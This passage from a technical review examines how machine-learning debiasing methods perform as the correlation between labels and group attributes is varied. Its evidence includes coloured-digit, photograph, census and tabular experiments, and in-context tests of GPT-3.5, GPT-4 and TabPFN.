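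They trained about 3,000 models on these images and on census data to compare ordinary networks with three debiasing methods. LAFTR is a form of adversarial training with versions for different fairness criteria. CFair uses a separate adversary for each class and gives both classes equal weight. FFVAE splits the representation into a part that holds information about the group and a part that should not, and classifies from the second part. The table shows accuracy and the size of the TPR gap, averaged over the two classes.

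| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully connected network | 95%, 0.03 | 81%, 0.35 | 56%, 0.85 |
| Ordinary, convolutional network | 96%, 0.02 | 88%, 0.22 | 56%, 0.88 |
| LAFTR, equal opportunity for even digits | 97%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.15 | 67%, 0.66 |
| CFair | 94%, 0.02 | 82%, 0.33 | 55%, 0.89 |
| FFVAE | 91%, 0.02 | 71%, 0.55 | 51%, 0.97 |

At a ratio of 0.5, the gap nearly vanishes on images, while on tweets it stayed between 0.13 and 0.19. Because the image groups differ only in colour, this supports the view that the remaining gap on tweets comes from the texts and their features.

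LAFTR helped at both skewed ratios, CFair made little difference and FFVAE did worse than no debiasing. At the 0.9 ratio, replacing the fully connected network with a convolutional one raised accuracy by 7 points, a larger gain than CFair's. The results also make the debiasing methods look better than they are, because Reddy and colleagues reported the best test result over all settings separately for each metric. The accuracy and the gap in one entry may therefore come from different models.

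The ordinary networks relied on colour more than their training data justified. If the tweet model's difficulty is set to match the convolutional network's 96% accuracy at 0.5, the model predicts 93% at 0.9 and 83% at 0.99, but the network reached only 88% and 56%. This is probably because colour is easier to learn than the shapes of digits. At 0.99, colour alone classifies all but 500 of the training images correctly, which leaves the network little error from which to learn the shapes.

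The grey box lowered accuracy less than background colour did at the same correlation with the label. The fully connected network was 86% accurate when the box matched the label 90% of the time and colour was balanced, and 81% accurate when colour had that correlation. With unlimited data, the best classifier would use the box and the colour equally, because both are fully visible. The gap between the two colours was only 0.07 in the box experiment, so measuring fairness by colour alone would have missed most of the problem.

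Making a color rare harmed the convolutional network much less when color was not correlated with class. When only 1% of the images in each class were blue, its accuracy stayed at 96%, while the fully connected network's accuracy fell to 84%.

This test is hard to run on census data about real people because researchers can't change anyone's age. Reddy and colleagues instead changed the age range that defined the group. People aged 25 to 43 made up half of both high and low earners, while people under 30 made up 6% of high earners and 36% of low earners. Changing the age range changes the correlation, but it also changes who is in the group. CFair did best on the under-30 version, with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.04, compared with 71% and 0.23 for the ordinary network. Its class weighting explains part of that lead, since three quarters of the training examples were low earners and the test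 set was balanced. A version of CFair without the weighting reached 75% accuracy.

### Photographs in colour and greyscale

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In the paper's skewed version of the set, 95% of the training images in five classes are in colour and 95% in the other five are greyscale. Every test image appears in both forms, so any difference between the colour and greyscale scores comes from colour alone.

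A network trained on this mixture classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly. One trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0%, so training with the skewed colour information gave lower accuracy than training with no colour information.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Oversampling the small cells | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 83.8% and 84.1% |
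| Predicting class and colour together, then correcting for cell size | 90.3% |
| Domain-independent classifier | 92.0% |

The domain-independent classifier has one shared network with two final layers, one trained on colour images and the other on greyscale images. For a new image, it adds the two layers' scores for each class. This works because the layers have opposite skews, which cancel. In the tweet model, the AAE layer would learn the log odds 2s + ln(p/(1 − p)) and the SAE layer 2s − ln(p/(1 − p)). Their sum is 4s at every training ratio, so the classifier doesn't need a new tweet's group label. Using only the layer that matched the test image gave 88.9%, hardly better than ordinary training.

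Adversarial training did worse than no debiasing here, although LAFTR had helped on the digits. This may be because the adversary removed more colour information here than LAFTR did. A separate classifier could still recognise the background colour from the LAFTR representations at least 94% of the time, whereas adversarial training on the photographs cut the recognition of colour from 99.0% to 78.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that a network trained only on colour images produced features from which a linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. Features that are useful for recognising objects apparently also contain information about colour, so removing them makes object recognition worse.

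The domain-independent classifier beat ordinary training at every skew tested, by a wider margin when the skew was stronger. Oversampling did better on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which attributes such as smiling are naturally correlated with gender. There, the domain-independent classifier raised mean average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones) from 74.7 to 76.3, while oversampling raised it to 77.6. Oversampling works better when the skew is moderate and the dataset is large, because the model then sees fewer repeats of the same images.

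### A milder skew changes the ranking

Lee and colleagues also compared eight debiasing methods with ordinary training at up to five levels of skew. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets for two of the methods. For the face photographs, the task is to recognise age, which is correlated with gender in the training data.

| Training images that go against the correlation | Digits, ordinary | Digits, BiasEnsemble | Birds, ordinary | Birds, SoftCon | Faces, ordinary | Faces, BiasEnsemble |
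|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.6% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 69.6% |
| 1% | 49.9% | 77.9% | 64.3% | 77.7% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 81.6% | 88.7% | 73.2% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 79.8% |
| 20% | 92.8% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 95.5% | 89.6% |

No method was the most accurate on every dataset and at every level of skew. BiasEnsemble nearly doubled accuracy on the most skewed digits but was worse than ordinary training on the least skewed ones. SoftCon's accuracy on birds hardly changed with the skew, but ordinary training overtook it at 20%.

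The mildest skew in this comparison, 20%, is the standard skew for the tweets, where all eight methods beat ordinary training. The contrast may arise because the tweet methods used group labels, while BiasEnsemble and similar methods have to guess which examples go against the correlation. It could also arise because the tweet task is harder, so ordinary training leaves more bias to correct.

### New methods at one fixed correlation

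Despite such results, researchers still publish new methods tested on only one version of each dataset, such as the version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) both report results of this kind.

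Li and colleagues' method finds images that go against the correlation by checking whether they lie closer to the average image of another class. The proof that this works assumes (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is the training ratio and B is the strength of the misleading feature relative to the real one. B must exceed 1.05 at a ratio of 0.95, 1.29 at 0.8, and 2.24 at 0.6. The theory therefore gives no guarantee at weaker correlations unless the misleading feature is much stronger, and the researchers acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method. Their experiments don't vary ρ, so they can't show the ratio at which the method stops working.

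Zhao and colleagues copied competing methods' scores from the original papers where they could. Their own method reached 90.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, less than one point above the best earlier method that didn't use group labels. Published scores for the same method can differ by far more than that. For GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever cell has the highest loss, Zhao and colleagues list 86.5%, Li and colleagues list 91.4%, and Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, lists 73.8%. A one-point lead over a copied score could easily come from a different network or tuning procedure.

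### Are different biases equivalent?

Mehta proposes that one kind of bias can stand in for another. If so, a sweep over correlation would also show how methods cope with an imbalance between groups. The proposal measures a correlation's strength by α, the difference between the two classes in the share of examples from one group. It treats this correlation as equivalent to an imbalance of

r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) × P(y = 1)/P(y = 0).

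Here r is the number of positive examples in that group divided by the number of negative ones. In the balanced design, however, both sides of the formula describe the same four cells of data, so it can't show that two different biases do equal harm. At a training ratio of 0.8, for example, α is 0.6 and the formula gives 4, which is also the ratio of happy to sad AAE tweets.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. One pairs a correlation of 0.95 with an imbalance of 10 to 1, although the formula gives 39 to 1 for that correlation. For another, the paper reports a difference of 3.7 points in worst-group accuracy between CelebA and census data, but its own results for ordinary training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points.

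The convolutional network classified the digits with 96% accuracy when the colours were imbalanced 99 to 1, but with only 56% accuracy when the 99-to-1 split was reversed between the classes. This doesn't contradict Mehta's formula, because r describes the balance of classes within a group. It does show that a method's success against a rare group is little evidence of how it will handle a correlation.

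### Examples in a prompt

Some models learn a task from labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. With these models, researchers can run a sweep by changing the examples, which takes much less compute than training a new model for every ratio.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It turned census records into sentences, put 32 labelled examples in the prompt and asked whether a new person earned more than $50,000. In the examples, it varied the share of high earners among men minus the share among women, which equals the label-group correlation when the classes and groups are balanced. This difference was always zero in the 200 test records. Each entry gives accuracy and the equalized-odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

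| Difference in the prompt examples | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5%, 0.06 | 72.0%, 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 69.5%, 0.06 | 78.5%, 0.14 |
| 1 | 70.5%, 0.20 | 79.0%, 0.34 |

The gap barely changed until every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was. If the examples were otherwise balanced, eight of the 32 contradicted this pattern at a difference of 0.5, and none did at 1. Perhaps a few counterexamples were enough to stop the models from predicting income from sex alone.

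Without examples, the gaps were 0.20 for GPT-3.5 and 0.26 for GPT-4, so balanced examples seem to have reduced a bias that the models already had. But with about 50 test people in each cell, the margin of error for a gap is roughly 0.18, so only the large changes deserve much weight. The rise in accuracy is puzzling, since a stronger correlation in the examples shouldn't help on test data that lack it, but the sets of examples may have differed in other ways.

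Both models are several generations old, and their input could hold at most 32 examples. The results suggest that such a sweep is feasible, but they are weaker evidence of how current models would respond. *TrustLDM* (2026) measures fairness in newer language models that can fill in words in any order, but its fairness comparisons vary that order and the surrounding text. With some added text, accuracy fell from about 61% to 50%. If the task has two classes, that would be no better than guessing, and a small gap between groups would be little evidence of fairness.

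TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, learns in the same way from rows of data. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether it relies on a misleading feature. They added a number to each row that averaged 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. In the test data, they changed only the average for positives, to −1.

| Accuracy after the change | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
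|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Bank customers | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Census income | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Law students | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to misleading correlations and treat the law data as an anomaly. However, the design suggests that TabPFN may be relying on the added number. After the change, positives and negatives both have low values, so a model that relies on this number labels nearly everyone negative. About three quarters of the people in the census data are negatives, so such a model would be about 75% accurate there, as TabPFN was. It would fail badly on the law data if most students there are positives. The heart data are the best evidence for robustness, because logistic regression fell to about the level of guessing on them and TabPFN did not.

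The experiment used only one correlation strength and a feature unrelated to any demographic group, unlike the sweep run on tweets. In a test closer to selection bias, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of certain subgroups from the training data, such as women with long working hours in the census data. The equalized-odds difference there rose from 0.29 to 0.34 for TabPFN and from 0.29 to 0.33 for a random forest, so TabPFN's pretraining gave no protection.

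Choosing the examples more carefully may help. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) compared three ways of preparing them for TabPFN and two similar models. Fairness improved most consistently when the prompt included only examples whose group a separate classifier couldn't predict with confidence, though accuracy fell slightly. Another method drew equal numbers of examples from each group, which alone doesn't remove a correlation between label and group.
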